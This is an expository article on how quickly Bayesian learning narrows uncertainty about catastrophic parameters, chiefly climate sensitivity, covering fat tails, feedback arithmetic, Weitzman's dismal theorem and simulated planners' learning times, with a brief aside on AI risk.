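# How fast uncertainty about catastrophic parameters resolves under Bayesian learning

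## What it means for uncertainty to resolve, and how its speed is measured

Bayesian learning means revising probabilities as evidence comes in. Its speed matters most when the unknown number is one that a catastrophe may depend on, such as how far the planet will warm if carbon dioxide doubles, or how likely advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause a disaster. Nobody knows either number well, but governments and companies still have to choose policies whose merits depend on them. They can take precautions now, or carry on and adjust once they know more.

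Webster (2000), in *The Curious Role of “Learning” in Climate Policy*, set out this choice for greenhouse gases. Some of these gases stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years, so the damage depends more on the accumulated stock than on any one year's emissions. A government that cuts emissions hard may discover that climate change was milder than it feared and that it spent the money for little benefit, while one that holds back may discover that climate change is worse than it expected when the gases are already in the air. Setting policy in steps makes this dilemma less severe. Webster, Jakobovits and Norton (2008), in *Learning about climate change and implications for near-term policy*, point out that today's decision only has to cover today's step, and later steps can respond to what people have learned by then.

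Much of the appeal of waiting comes from the prospect of correcting decisions as knowledge improves. According to O'Neill, Crutzen and colleagues in *Learning and climate change*, the view that action should wait for better knowledge continues to influence the international debate. But a correction helps only if the information arrives while the harm can still be corrected, so the argument for waiting requires an estimate of how fast people learn.

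### Updating a belief

A prior is the set of probabilities a person gives to the possible values of an unknown before seeing a piece of evidence. A posterior is the set she holds afterwards. Bayes' rule gets her from one to the other, and with two hypotheses it is easiest to use in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other.

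Suppose a technology is either dangerous or safe, and someone puts the chance of danger at 20 percent, which is odds of 1 to 4. A test raises an alarm 60 percent of the time if the technology is dangerous and 20 percent of the time if it is safe. An alarm therefore has a likelihood ratio of 3 and moves the odds to 3 to 4, a probability of about 43 percent. If the test raises no alarm, the ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.8, or one half, and the odds drop to 1 to 8, about 11 percent. Neither result settles the question. Five independent tests in a row would have to raise no alarm to bring the probability of danger below 1 percent.

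How fast uncertainty resolves depends on how much the probability of the evidence differs between the two hypotheses. An observation that is equally probable under both has a likelihood ratio of 1, so no number of such observations will change the odds.

Before running the test, the same person can work out what to expect of her own future opinion. The alarm has a 28 percent chance of sounding (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2), so she has a 28 percent chance of ending up at 43 percent and a 72 percent chance of ending up at 11 percent. The average of the two, weighted by those chances, is 20 percent, which is her current belief. For any Bayesian and any evidence, today's belief equals the expected future belief, which mathematicians call the martingale property. She can be sure that the test will change her belief, but she can't expect it to rise or fall on average. If she expected to be more worried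 next year, she would already have a reason to be more worried now.

The average here uses her own probabilities. An outsider who knew that the technology was safe would expect her belief to fall to about 17 percent on average after one test. Researchers who simulate learning usually take the outsider's position. They fix a true value, generate data from it, and see how long a simulated learner takes to get near it.

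Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, derive a second result from the martingale property. They measure a belief's movement by the sum of its squared changes, and the uncertainty of a belief p by p(1 − p), which is largest at 50 percent. They show that a Bayesian's movement must equal her reduction in uncertainty on average. In their example, someone watches two fair coins land one after the other and holds a belief about getting two heads. She starts at 25 percent. If the first coin lands heads, she moves to 50 percent, and then to 100 or 0. If it lands tails, she drops to 0 and stays there. The squared changes add up to 5/16 if the first coin lands heads and 1/16 if it lands tails, which average to 3/16, the uncertainty she started with. Someone whose beliefs keep swinging widely without becoming more certain is therefore probably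 not updating as a Bayesian would.

A single piece of evidence can still leave a person less certain than before. The alarm in the example did, since 43 percent is closer to 50 percent than 20 percent is. Hannart, Ghil and colleagues (2013) argue in *Disconcerting learning on climate sensitivity and the uncertain future of uncertainty* that uncertainty about the climate tends to grow this way even as knowledge improves. A Bayesian with a sound prior cannot expect her variance to rise on average, so if ranges usually widened, the most likely explanation would be that the earlier ones were too narrow.

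### How precision accumulates

Most unknowns have more than two possible values. The standard case is a quantity with a normal (bell-shaped) prior, which the learner observes through normal noise of known size. Here it is convenient to work with precision, which is one over the variance, because precisions add. With prior variance v and noise variance r, the posterior variance after n independent observations is

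1 / (1/v + n/r)

If the prior is centred on 3 with a standard deviation of 1, and the observation noise has a standard deviation of 2, then v = 1 and r = 4. After 12 observations the precision is 1 + 3 = 4, so the variance is 1/4 and the standard deviation has halved to 0.5. Each further halving takes four times as many observations as the one before, so the second takes another 48 and the third another 192.

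The values of the observations affect the estimate but do not appear in the formula, so the rate at which the estimate tightens is known in advance. It therefore makes sense to forecast a learning time, meaning the time until the posterior meets a stated standard, before any data exist.

Real measurements violate these assumptions, mostly in ways that slow learning. Noise in one year's temperature carries over into the next, so a decade of readings contains less information than ten independent ones. An error that affects every observation equally never averages out. If its variance is s, the posterior variance can't fall below 1/(1/v + 1/s), however long the record. Aerosols, the fine particles from burning fuel, have a similar effect on the climate record because they offset an uncertain amount of the warming from carbon dioxide. A second unknown in the same equation has a related effect.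 Webster and colleagues found that learning how strongly the climate responds takes longer when the rate at which the ocean absorbs heat is also uncertain, unless the learner also uses another kind of measurement, such as sea level.

### Why climate is the best-studied case

The uncertain parameter is climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. The IPCC, the United Nations panel that assesses climate science, gave a best estimate of 3 °C in its sixth assessment report, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C and a very likely range of 2 to 5 °C. Because the deep ocean takes centuries to warm, researchers also use the transient climate response, the warming when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising 1 percent a year.

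Probability distributions for climate sensitivity tend to have a fat upper tail, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially. A normal distribution puts 0.13 percent of its probability more than three standard deviations above the mean, while a Pareto distribution, the usual model of a fat tail, can put 1.5 percent there (Conte and Kelly, 2021, *Understanding the Improbable*). When the outcomes in the tail are catastrophic, that small difference in probability can dominate a decision.

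Economists study such decisions with integrated assessment models, which combine models of the economy and the climate to compare policies. When these models include learning, a simulated planner sets emissions, observes a noisy temperature each year and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. *Learning Climate Sensitivity from Future Observations, Fast and Slow* (Bauer, Proistosescu and Droegemeier, 2025) lists the studies that have used synthetic future observations to estimate the speed of learning, starting with Kelly and Kolstad (1999).

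This literature grew up around climate because the unknown parameter has an agreed definition, instruments record relevant data every year, and physical models give the probability of those data under each candidate value (the likelihood). Few other catastrophic risks have even two of these three features.

### What counts as having learned

Studies of learning speed use different standards for when uncertainty counts as resolved, and the choice of standard can affect the measured speed more than anything else in the model.

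One way to measure how fast uncertainty resolves is to track how much the posterior narrows. Bauer and colleagues track the range between its 5th and 95th percentiles and compare it with the prior's. Percentiles are a safer measure than variance for the climate sensitivity because, as Conte and Kelly note, the fat tail physicists derive for it implies an infinite variance. The posterior can also narrow around a wrong value, so Bauer and colleagues separately record how far the central estimate is from the true value they built into the simulation.

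A more definite measure is the time a hypothesis test takes to reject a particular wrong value. In *Historical and future learning about climate sensitivity*, Urban, Holden and colleagues (2014) calculated when temperature and ocean-heat records would allow an observer to distinguish between pairs of values, such as 3 °C and 4.5 °C. The date differs from pair to pair, so a learning time of this kind means little unless the two values are also reported.

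The strictest standard in common use requires the learner to estimate the value to within 5 percent of the truth at 95 percent confidence. Leach used it in 2007, and Kelly and Tan (2013), in *Learning and Climate Feedbacks*, call it full learning. They contrast it with partial learning, in which the planner rejects the dangerous values with high confidence but remains uncertain about the exact value. Their planner must reject the upper tail at the 99 or 99.9 percent level and keep rejecting it, since an unusual year can reverse an earlier rejection. Counting the first rejection as final would shorten the average wait at the 99.9 percent level from about 15 years to about 10.

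Partial learning depends heavily on where the tail begins. Kelly and Tan place that border 1.5 °C above the planner's current best estimate, so it moves as the estimate changes. If the true sensitivity is 5 °C, the planner completes partial learning by ruling out values above roughly 6.5 °C, which is useful but does not show that the danger has passed. They chose a moving border because when the true value lies just below a fixed border, learning whether it is on the safe or the dangerous side takes almost as long as learning the exact value.

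In the normal example, some standards for resolution take far longer to meet than others. Suppose the true value is 3, the estimate stays there, and any value above 4.5 is dangerous. After 6 observations, the probability of a dangerous value is under 1 percent. The 95 percent interval first fits within 5 percent of the truth, between 2.85 and 3.15, at observation 679. With one observation a year, the first standard takes six years to meet and the second takes nearly seven centuries. The edge of the narrow band is ten times closer to the truth than the dangerous region is, and because the standard deviation shrinks only with the square root of the number of observations, making it ten times smaller takes roughly a hundred times as many observations.

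Kelly and Tan's climate model shows the same pattern. Their simulation starts in 2005 with a true sensitivity of 2.76 °C, and the planner rejects everything above 4.26 °C at the 99.9 percent level after about 7 years, while full learning takes about 64 years. By 2015 in the simulation, the probability of the tail has fallen from 16.5 percent to 0.02 percent, but the 95 percent interval still runs from 2.39 to 3.30 °C. The gap between rejecting the tail and full learning is smaller than in the normal example, partly because the signal strengthens as the planet warms, with each year adding precision in proportion to the square of the warming so far. Scientists' actual estimates have narrowed much more slowly. The very likely range in the IPCC's sixth assessment, published in 2021, still reached 5 °C.

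### Two opposite meanings of "wait"

In climate policy, waiting to learn usually means delaying precaution, so emissions continue and the world runs the risk while evidence builds up. In arguments about AI, it often means delaying development, so people forgo the technology's benefits until they understand its dangers better. Slow learning counts against both kinds of waiting, because harm may come before the warning if precaution is delayed, and a delay in development may last a long time and yield little.

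Irreversibility has also been used to argue for both lower and higher emissions now. Webster recounts that some economists, starting with Arrow and Fisher in 1974, argued that the chance to learn favours lower emissions now because some damage is permanent. Others argued that it favours higher emissions now because money invested in long-lived equipment is hard to recover if the cuts prove unnecessary. Webster's analysis found that the prospect of learning can shift today's policy in either direction, but has no effect if today's step leaves the marginal costs of later steps unchanged.

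Some information arrives simply as time passes (learning by waiting), and some arrives only as people scale up or use the technology (learning by doing). Climate involves some learning by doing, because less warming gives a fainter signal. Kelly and Tan found this effect small. When they made their planner more patient, and so stricter about emissions, the 95 percent interval in the simulated 2015 was 2.37 to 3.31 °C, barely wider than before. The effect could be much larger for a technology whose dangers show up only in systems that nobody has built yet, since a pause in building them might also hold back most of the evidence.

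## Why the upper end of climate sensitivity is hard to rule out: the theory

In 1979 a committee of the US National Research Council estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5 °C. According to *Climate sensitivity* (Roe and Bauman, 2012), three decades of research then gave scientists great confidence in the lower end of that range but much less in the upper end. Noisy data and the ocean's slow response are part of the reason. *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?* (Roe and Baker, 2007) argues that, more fundamentally, the long upper tail follows from the arithmetic of feedbacks and would remain even after considerable progress in understanding the climate.

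### From feedbacks to a skewed curve

If extra carbon dioxide changed the temperature and nothing else, doubling it would warm the planet by about 1.2 °C. The doubling adds about 4 watts of heating per square metre, and each of those watts warms the surface by about 0.3 °C. In reality, warming has side effects that cause more warming. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is itself a greenhouse gas, and melting ice exposes darker ground, which absorbs more sunlight. Clouds change too, but the predicted changes differ between models.

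Roe and Baker assume that each degree of warming adds a constant amount of further heating, C. The total warming ΔT then has to satisfy

ΔT = λ₀ × (ΔR + C × ΔT)

where ΔR is the heating from the carbon dioxide and λ₀ is the warming per watt without feedbacks. Write ΔT₀ for the no-feedback warming λ₀ΔR, and f for λ₀C. Collecting the terms in ΔT gives

ΔT = ΔT₀ / (1 − f)

The feedback factor f is the number of degrees of further temperature change that each degree of change causes. If f is 0.65, an initial warming of 1.2 °C causes another 0.78 °C, which causes another 0.51 °C, and so on, for a total of 3.4 °C.

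Dividing by 1 − f makes warming more sensitive to errors that raise f than to equal errors that lower it. Lowering f from 0.65 to 0.52 reduces warming by 0.9 °C, to 2.5 °C, while raising it from 0.65 to 0.78 increases warming by 2 °C, to 5.5 °C. The closer f is to 1, the more a given error changes the warming. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, uses an estimate that greenhouse gases released by a warming planet, from sources such as thawing permafrost, add 0.067 to f. That would raise a sensitivity of 3.4 °C to 4.2 °C, but a sensitivity of 7 °C to 11.5 °C.

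Nobody knows f exactly, so Roe and Baker give it a normal distribution with mean f̄ and standard deviation σ. The probability density for warming is then

h(ΔT) = [1 / (σ√(2π))] × (ΔT₀ / ΔT²) × exp{ −½ [(1 − f̄ − ΔT₀/ΔT) / σ]² }

For their main illustration they use a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.13, typical of what researchers find when they compare climate models. The median warming is 3.4 °C. The 5th percentile is 2.1 °C and the 95th is 8.6 °C, so the upper tail stretches about four times as far from the median as the lower one. The chance of exceeding 4.5 °C is 26 percent. (These figures leave out the 0.4 percent of the bell curve at or above f = 1, where the formula breaks down and the warming would run away.)

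For very large ΔT, the exponential term approaches a constant and the density falls only as 1/ΔT². The tail is therefore fat in the strict sense, and the distribution's mean is infinite. No reduction in σ changes this power, but a smaller σ leaves less probability in the tail. Halving σ cuts the density at the far end of the tail by a factor of about 26,000.

### How much would better knowledge of feedbacks help?

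Roe and Baker concluded that foreseeable progress in understanding physical processes would "not yield large reductions in the envelope of climate sensitivity". This can be checked with their formula. The table keeps the mean of f at 0.65 and varies only its standard deviation.

| Standard deviation of f | 95th percentile of warming | Chance above 4.5 °C | Chance of 4.5 to 8 °C | Chance above 8 °C |
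|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 15.1 °C | 31% | 19% | 12% |
| 0.13 | 8.6 °C | 26% | 20% | 6% |
| 0.10 | 6.5 °C | 20% | 18% | 2% |
| 0.065 | 4.9 °C | 10% | 10% | 0.1% |

Halving the standard deviation of f from 0.13 to 0.065 lowers the 95th percentile of climate sensitivity from 8.6 to 4.9 °C. It also cuts the chance of exceeding 4.5 °C by more than half and the chance of exceeding 8 °C to almost zero. These reductions are large, so they do not support the claim that narrowing the uncertainty in f helps little.

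The claim rests on the column for 4.5 to 8 °C, the band just above the range that the IPCC considered likely in 2007. The probability of warming in this band barely changes as the standard deviation of f falls from 0.20 to 0.10. Roe and Baker noted that the probability of warming above 8 °C falls steadily as f becomes better known, but they gave more weight to the 4.5 to 8 °C band in their conclusion.

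Hannart, Dufresne and Naveau (2009), in *Why climate sensitivity may not be so unpredictable?*, traced the problem to this choice of measure. A band somewhat above the centre of a distribution contains no probability when the distribution is very narrow, and almost none when it is extremely wide, because the probability has spread far beyond the band. Between these extremes, the probability in the band rises, levels off and falls again as the distribution widens, so over some range of widths it hardly changes. This would happen with any quantity and has nothing to do with the climate. When Hannart and colleagues used ordinary measures of spread for both warming and f, the uncertainty in warming shrank roughly in proportion to the uncertainty in f, or slightly faster. In the example above, the middle half of the distribution narrows from a width of 1.8 °C to 0.9 °C.

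They accepted the other half of Roe and Baker's argument, that strong feedbacks magnify small uncertainties. Near f = 0.65, each 0.01 of uncertainty in f becomes about 0.1 °C of uncertainty in warming.

Hannart and colleagues are right about the mathematics, so the original claim now depends on how hard it is in practice to halve the uncertainty in f. In one of the model comparisons that Roe and Baker used, the standard deviation is 0.12 for cloud feedback, 0.04 for water vapour combined with the change of temperature with height, and 0.02 for the reflectivity of ice and snow. If these errors are independent, they combine to 0.13, with clouds contributing nearly nine tenths of the variance. Eliminating the other two errors would only reduce the total to 0.12. If those two stayed the same, scientists would have to cut the uncertainty about clouds to about 0.05 to halve the total.

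The errors may not be independent, however. Huybers (2010), in *Compensation between Model Feedbacks and Curtailment of Climate Sensitivity*, found that across 12 climate model runs, models with stronger cloud feedback tended to have weaker feedback from the other sources. The 95 percent interval for sensitivity was 2.1 to 5.5 °C with this offsetting and 1.9 to 8.0 °C without it. Treating the errors as independent exaggerates the tail if the offsetting reflects real physics, but if it comes from the way modellers build and adjust their models, the 2.1 to 5.5 °C interval is too narrow.

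### Does the choice of prior create the tail?

The climate scientists James Annan and Julia Hargreaves raised a different objection to long-tailed estimates. Many studies started from a uniform prior on climate sensitivity, which treats every value up to some maximum as equally probable. This prior is a strong assumption, although researchers chose it to express ignorance. A uniform prior from 0 to 10 °C gives a 55 percent chance of a sensitivity above 4.5 °C before anyone looks at any data.

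The choice of prior can change the posterior substantially. As before, the evidence about f is assumed to be normally distributed around 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.13. Combining it with a uniform prior on f, which Roe and Baker show is equivalent to using their formula, gives a 26 percent chance that sensitivity exceeds 4.5 °C. With a uniform prior on sensitivity from 0 to 10 °C, the same evidence gives a 53 percent chance, and extending that prior to 20 °C raises it to 64 percent. The probability keeps rising with the cut-off because the evidence can't completely rule out very high sensitivities. Sensitivities of 20 °C and 40 °C correspond to f = 0.94 and f = 0.97, which are hard to tell apart when f is measured only to within 0.13.

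So the objection applies much more strongly to studies with a uniform prior on sensitivity than to Roe and Baker. A uniform prior on f already favours low sensitivities, since half of the interval from 0 to 1 corresponds to warming of less than 2.4 °C. But it is still a choice, and it affects the result because the evidence is so weak.

Annan and Hargreaves also complained that the long-tailed studies each used only a small part of the available evidence. Combining several lines of evidence should shorten the tail, because precisions add. Four independent estimates of f, each with a standard deviation of 0.13, have a combined standard deviation of 0.065, as in the bottom row of the table. In reply, Roe and Bauman accept that combined estimates can be narrower and less skewed, but object that the result is critically sensitive to the prior and to how independent the lines of evidence are,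 and that nobody can settle either objectively. This is a fair warning about the exact percentages but a weaker defence of the tail itself, since lines of evidence do not have to be fully independent to add information. By 2013 Annan considered a sensitivity slightly below 2 °C much more plausible than anything above 4.5 °C, according to dana1981 (2013) on the website Skeptical Science.

### Does the tail survive nonlinear feedbacks?

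The formula also assumes that f stays the same however much the planet warms. Zaliapin and Ghil (2010), in *Another Look at Climate Sensitivity*, call this the main flaw in the analysis. They argue that the extreme response near f = 1 appears only in essentially linear systems, and that Roe and Baker obtained it by linearising a nonlinear model.

The upper end of the range is sensitive to whether f changes as the planet warms. If f falls by 0.01 for every degree of warming, a planet that starts with f = 1 settles at about 11 °C of warming instead of warming without limit. In the worked example, the median drops only from 3.4 to 3.1 °C, while the 95th percentile drops from 8.6 to about 6 °C. If f instead rises by 0.01 per degree, the equation has no solution for any starting value above about 0.78, which corresponds to a sensitivity of 5.5 °C in the linear formula. Warming then continues until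 something outside the formula stops it. Zaliapin and Ghil agree that the climate can be extremely sensitive in roughly this way, through tipping points that a linear analysis can't represent.

Roe and Baker anticipated the objection and made a preliminary check. They estimated that nonlinearities in two well-understood processes, heat emission by a warmer surface and the water vapour feedback, were equivalent to lowering f by 0.01 to 0.02. Removing the skew entirely would take changes about 25 times as large. They conceded that several other nonlinear interactions, which would be far harder to measure than the linear feedbacks, might together add about 0.1 to the standard deviation of f.

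Roe and Bauman later cited a survey of a dozen studies in which f changed by less than 0.04 per degree, and typically by much less. The survey, which Roe co-wrote, concluded that this had little effect on the shape of the distribution. The models disagreed on whether sensitivity rises or falls as the planet warms. In an extreme experiment with 32 times the pre-industrial level of carbon dioxide, one model's sensitivity fell by 40 percent.

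These replies make a good case that the distribution is skewed, but they don't show that the linear formula is reliable at the far upper end. There, a drift in f well within the surveyed limit moves the 95th percentile by more than 2 °C, so the formula's probabilities for warming of 10 °C or more deserve little confidence.

### Why this century is easier to predict than the eventual warming

Everything so far concerns the warming after the planet has fully adjusted. Baker and Roe (2009), in *The Shape of Things to Come*, asked what the distribution looks like on the way there. Their answer depends on the deep ocean, which draws heat away from the surface for as long as it remains colder than its eventual temperature. This damps surface warming just as a negative feedback would, except that the effect fades as the ocean warms up. In simplified form,

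ΔT(t) = ΔT₀ / (1 − f + u(t))

where u(t) is the strength of the ocean's uptake, which declines towards zero over time.

The extra term keeps the denominator away from zero, where small changes in f produce large changes in warming. If u is 0.3, an illustrative value, the median warming is 1.8 °C and the 5th to 95th percentile range is 1.4 to 2.7 °C. Once u has reached zero, the same uncertainty about f gives a range of 2.1 to 8.6 °C.

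Roe and Bauman simulated a sudden doubling of carbon dioxide with a fuller version of the model, using the same mean and standard deviation for f. The temperature distribution started out symmetric and became skewed only gradually. Even in their most extreme case, with f three standard deviations above the mean, warming took about 250 years to reach 6 °C, although f was 1.04, which is formally a runaway. A more sensitive climate adjusts more slowly because the strong feedbacks that raise its final temperature also slow its loss of excess heat. The adjustment time grows roughly with the square of the sensitivity, so if a planet with a sensitivity of 1.5 °C needs 50 years to complete most of its warming, one with a sensitivity of 15 °C needs about 5,000. The possible temperature has an upper limit at any finite date, so strictly the fat tail exists only as time goes to infinity.

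This helps anyone planning for the next hundred years, but it makes the eventual warming harder to learn. With u at 0.3, a planet that will eventually warm by 3.4 °C has warmed by 1.8 °C, and one that will eventually warm by 8.6 °C has warmed by 2.7 °C. A difference of more than 5 °C in eventual warming therefore appears in the temperature record as less than 1 °C, which keeps the likelihood ratio of each noisy reading close to 1.

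### When the spread itself must be learned

Roe and Baker treated the spread of f as known. The economist Weitzman asked what happens when people also have to learn the spread from data. He regarded Roe and Baker's mechanism as one of many with a common cause, the difficulty of inferring the probability of events far outside past experience.

His model concerns consumption, the economist's measure of living standards, after subtracting climate damage. Let Y, the logarithm of future consumption relative to today's, have a normal distribution with a known mean and an unknown standard deviation s. The learner starts with a prior on s proportional to 1/sᵏ, where a larger k means stronger prior knowledge that s is small, and sees n observations. To predict the next outcome, she averages the normal distribution over every value of s she still considers possible. The result is a Student-t distribution,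 whose tail density falls only as a power of the distance from the centre. The power is n + k, so more data make the tail thinner, but no finite amount makes it as thin as a normal tail.

The difference is large when data are scarce. If s is known, the chance of an outcome more than five standard deviations below the mean is about 1 in 3.5 million. If the learner has estimated s from 100 observations, with k equal to 1, the chance is about 1 in 800,000. With 30 observations it is 1 in 86,000, and with 10 it is 1 in 3,700.

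Weitzman then asked how much consumption people should give up today to secure one extra unit in the future. An extra unit is worth more to people who have less. In the standard formula Weitzman uses, its value is proportional to exp(−ηY), where η measures aversion to risk. With η at 2, which Weitzman considers reasonable, halving consumption makes the extra unit four times as valuable. As Y falls, this value grows exponentially, while the Student-t probability shrinks only as a power. An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the expected value is infinite however many observations the learner has.

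Weitzman put a floor under consumption to get a finite answer. He tied the floor to a parameter λ, the value society places on its own survival. This is analogous to the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from how much people pay to reduce their risk of death. With η at 2, a λ of 100 implies a floor of about 1 percent of today's consumption, and a λ of 1,000 implies 0.1 percent. His "dismal theorem" holds that for any given n and k, the amount of consumption people should give up today for a sure unit of consumption in the future grows without limit as λ does.

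One reply is that the sun supplies energy at a finite rate, so the temperature can't rise forever. If people would still have something to consume after the damage at the highest possible temperature, the infinity disappears. Capping the value of an extra unit of consumption would also remove it. Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, concluded more generally that the theorem needs special conditions and does not apply to a wide range of uncertain situations.

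Weitzman had addressed this in advance. He granted, for the sake of argument, that a law of physics might cap the warming, but argued that the damage at very high temperatures would remain so uncertain that the loss of welfare was "essentially unbounded for practical purposes". Imposing a cap makes the loss large but finite, but its size then depends on where the cap is, and nobody has a good way of choosing the cap. Weitzman (2011) later stressed that he was much more committed to the basic ideas about fat-tailed uncertainty than to the technicalities.

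The physical reply is weak when data are scarce and becomes stronger as they accumulate. In Weitzman's formula with η at 2 and k at 1, the contributions of possible losses to the expected value shrink as losses increase beyond the ordinary range, but past a certain point they grow again, which makes the expected value infinite. With 10 observations, they start growing once consumption has fallen to about 0.4 percent of today's level. That is a collapse of civilisation, which people do worry about, and it lies between the two floors that Weitzman calculated. With 50 observations, they start growing only below a hundred-billionth of today's consumption, which does not describe any possible human situation.

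The theorem also has limited implications for learning, because it fixes the amount of data and lets λ grow. Weitzman showed that if λ is fixed and the data accumulate, the expected value converges to the correct finite number. His model has only two periods, the present and a future about two centuries away, and he acknowledged that it plays down people's ability to learn and adapt in between.

The ocean's slow warming further weakens the practical conclusion. Roe and Bauman ran their temperature paths through a damage function that Weitzman designed to make high temperatures ruinous, in which consumption falls by half at 6 °C of warming and by 99 percent at 12 °C. The worst outcomes arrive only after centuries, and the calculation discounted future losses at about 6 percent a year, so it implied that people should pay less than 1 percent of consumption to avoid the effects of a doubling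 of carbon dioxide. That result depends as much on the discount rate as on the physics, and the discount rate follows from assuming that the economy keeps growing at 2 percent a year.

### How much more information would be needed

None of these results predicts how fast the standard deviation of f will fall. But Roe and Baker's formula gives the tail for any standard deviation, so it can show how much information, measured as precision, different criteria for learning require. The next table starts from a standard deviation of 0.13 and assumes that the mean stays at 0.65.

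| Standard to meet | Standard deviation of f required | Total information, as a multiple of today's |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1% chance of warming above 8 °C | 0.086 | 2.3 |
| Less than 5% chance of warming above 4.5 °C | 0.051 | 6.6 |
| Less than 1% chance of warming above 4.5 °C | 0.036 | 13 |
| Within 5% of the true value at 95% confidence | 0.009 | about 210 |

Ruling out the most extreme warming takes about twice the information that a standard deviation of 0.13 represents, while full learning takes about two hundred times as much. The skew matters less here than how far the value to be rejected is from the central estimate. A sensitivity of 8 °C corresponds to an f 0.20 above the mean, while 4.5 °C corresponds to one only 0.08 above it. If the true f were higher than 0.65, every standard for ruling out dangerous warming would take longer to meet, and some could never be met because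 the true sensitivity would be at or above the value to be rejected.

Turning these multiples into years requires a model of how fast the climate record supplies information.

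## Simulated planners who learn about the climate while setting policy

Economists estimate how many years learning takes by simulating a planner in an integrated assessment model. Each year the planner divides the world's output between consumption, investment and emission cuts. It then observes a temperature that is partly due to random weather, and revises its beliefs and policy.

The planner takes its future learning into account, so its best policy today depends on the mean and variance of its estimate of the sensitivity, as well as on the state of the economy and the climate. Kelly and Tan measured how fast the planner learns for 50 possible true values of the sensitivity, with 150 runs of random weather for each.

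### The temperature equation

Most of these studies use some version of the same equation. In Kelly and Tan's version, next year's warming is

T(t+1) = T(t) + [F(t) − T(t)/λ] / H + weather

where T is the warming since pre-industrial times, F is the extra heating from greenhouse gases, H is the heat capacity of the upper ocean, and λ is the eventual warming per watt of heating once the feedbacks have acted. A warmer planet radiates more heat to space. T/λ is that extra loss, so the bracket is the planet's energy imbalance. Collecting terms gives

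T(t+1) = a × T(t) + b × log₂(M(t)/M₀) + weather

where M/M₀ is the ratio of greenhouse gases to their pre-industrial level. The coefficient a equals 1 − 1/(λH) and is the share of one year's warming that carries over to the next. The coefficient b is the warming that doubled gases add in a single year. If the gases stay doubled, warming settles at b/(1 − a), which is the climate sensitivity.

Kelly and Tan set b at 0.97 and the standard deviation of the weather at 0.11 °C. They treat a as unknown, with the mean of 0.65 and standard deviation of 0.13 that Roe and Baker gave the feedback factor. The planner's central estimate of the sensitivity is therefore 0.97/0.35, or about 2.76 °C.

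### One unknown, and the cost of a cautious policy

*Bayesian learning, growth, and pollution* (Kelly and Kolstad, 1999) was the first of these studies. Its planner does not know the heat capacity, H, and takes about 90 years on average to reach an estimate statistically close to the true value, at the 5 percent significance level. At the time, people commonly expected the uncertainty to resolve much sooner.

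They also proved that stricter emissions policy slows learning. The equation divides the energy imbalance by H, so when the imbalance is small, every value of H gives nearly the same temperature next year. Cutting emissions shrinks the imbalance, and because information grows with the square of the signal, half the imbalance gives a quarter of the information. When a is the unknown, the signal is the warming itself, so a planner that holds warming at 1 °C learns a quarter as much each year as one that lets it reach 2 °C.

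In principle, this gives a planner a reason to emit more than it otherwise would, as an experiment, but the effect is small in Kelly and Tan's model. Kelly, Heutel and colleagues found in *Solar Geoengineering, Learning, and Experimentation* that deploying solar geoengineering, which cools the planet by reflecting sunlight, slows learning, even though it might seem like a way to learn about the climate. Geoengineering brings the temperature change closer to zero, which makes the change harder to distinguish from random variation in the weather. Their planner still uses some geoengineering for the cooling.

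### Two unknowns

Leach (2007), in *The climate change learning curve*, made both a and b unknown. The learning time rose to thousands of years.

Different pairs of values for a and b can fit the same record. Suppose greenhouse gases are 41 percent above their pre-industrial level, so that log₂(M/M₀) is 0.5, and the planet has warmed by 1 °C. The forecast for next year is about 1.13 °C whether a is 0.65 and b is 0.97, or a is 0.90 and b is 0.47. The first pair implies a climate sensitivity of about 2.8 °C and the second 4.7 °C. As long as the warming and the logarithm of the gas level rise in proportion, the two forecasts stay identical, so the warming trend gives a likelihood ratio of 1 between the pairs.

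The two cases differ in how long the effect of an unusually warm year lasts. In the first, 65 percent of it is left a year later, and in the second, 90 percent. This difference is a weak source of information. If a is the fraction left after a year, the standard error of an estimate of a that uses only the persistence of the weather is roughly the square root of (1 − a²)/n after n years of data. If a is 0.65, it takes about 2,100 years to estimate it to within 5 percent at 95 percent confidence. This rough calculation is not Leach's own, but it gives the same order of magnitude as Leach's result.

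The estimate of thousands of years is a worst case in one respect, because the planner looks only at surface temperature and ignores other evidence, such as ocean heat and past climates, that would help separate the two coefficients. Leach's result is better read as a warning that the 90-year estimate depends heavily on assuming the planner already knows everything about the climate except one unknown.

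### Rejecting the tail

Kelly and Tan confirmed that full learning is slow, taking their planner 57 years if climate sensitivity is 2 °C, 64 years if it is 2.76 °C and 106 years if it is 5 °C. They also examined how soon the planner could reject the tail, which begins 1.5 °C above the planner's current best estimate.

The introduction to their 2013 draft gives three answers, each under a different condition: about 8 years, about 17 years and almost 50 years.

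- The 8 years assumes that the true sensitivity is 2.76 °C, exactly where the planner's beliefs started. The results section puts this figure at 7.2 years.
- The 17 years is an average over all the true values that the planner considers possible, weighted by its prior. The results table gives 14.6 years for the same 99.9 percent confidence level, and 9.0 years for 99 percent.
- The almost 50 years applies when the tail begins at 10 °C, which means a true sensitivity of about 8.5 °C.

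The times are short because the planner can learn from ordinary years and does not have to wait for a rare disaster. A sensitivity of 4.26 °C corresponds to an a of 0.77, and a sensitivity of 2.76 °C to an a of 0.65. Once the planet has warmed by 1 °C, the two values give forecasts for next year that differ by 0.12 °C, slightly more than the standard deviation of the weather. If 2.76 °C is true, each ordinary year multiplies the odds in its favour by about 1.9 on average, and ten such years multiply them by more than 500. The tail also starts with only about 16 percent of the probability, so it doesn't take much evidence to push it below 1 percent.

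Learning is slower when the true climate sensitivity is high. The planner has to move its estimate away from a moderate prior and then distinguish a high sensitivity from a still higher one, even though the corresponding values of *a* are close together (0.81 for 5 °C and 0.85 for 6.5 °C). At 1 °C of warming, the forecasts for these two sensitivities differ by less than 0.05 °C, and a year of data multiplies the odds between them by only about 1.09. A more sensitive planet warms faster, which partly offsets this. With a true sensitivity of 5 °C, the planner rejects the tail at the 99.9 percent level after about 16 years, but for the highest values it takes 90 years or more.

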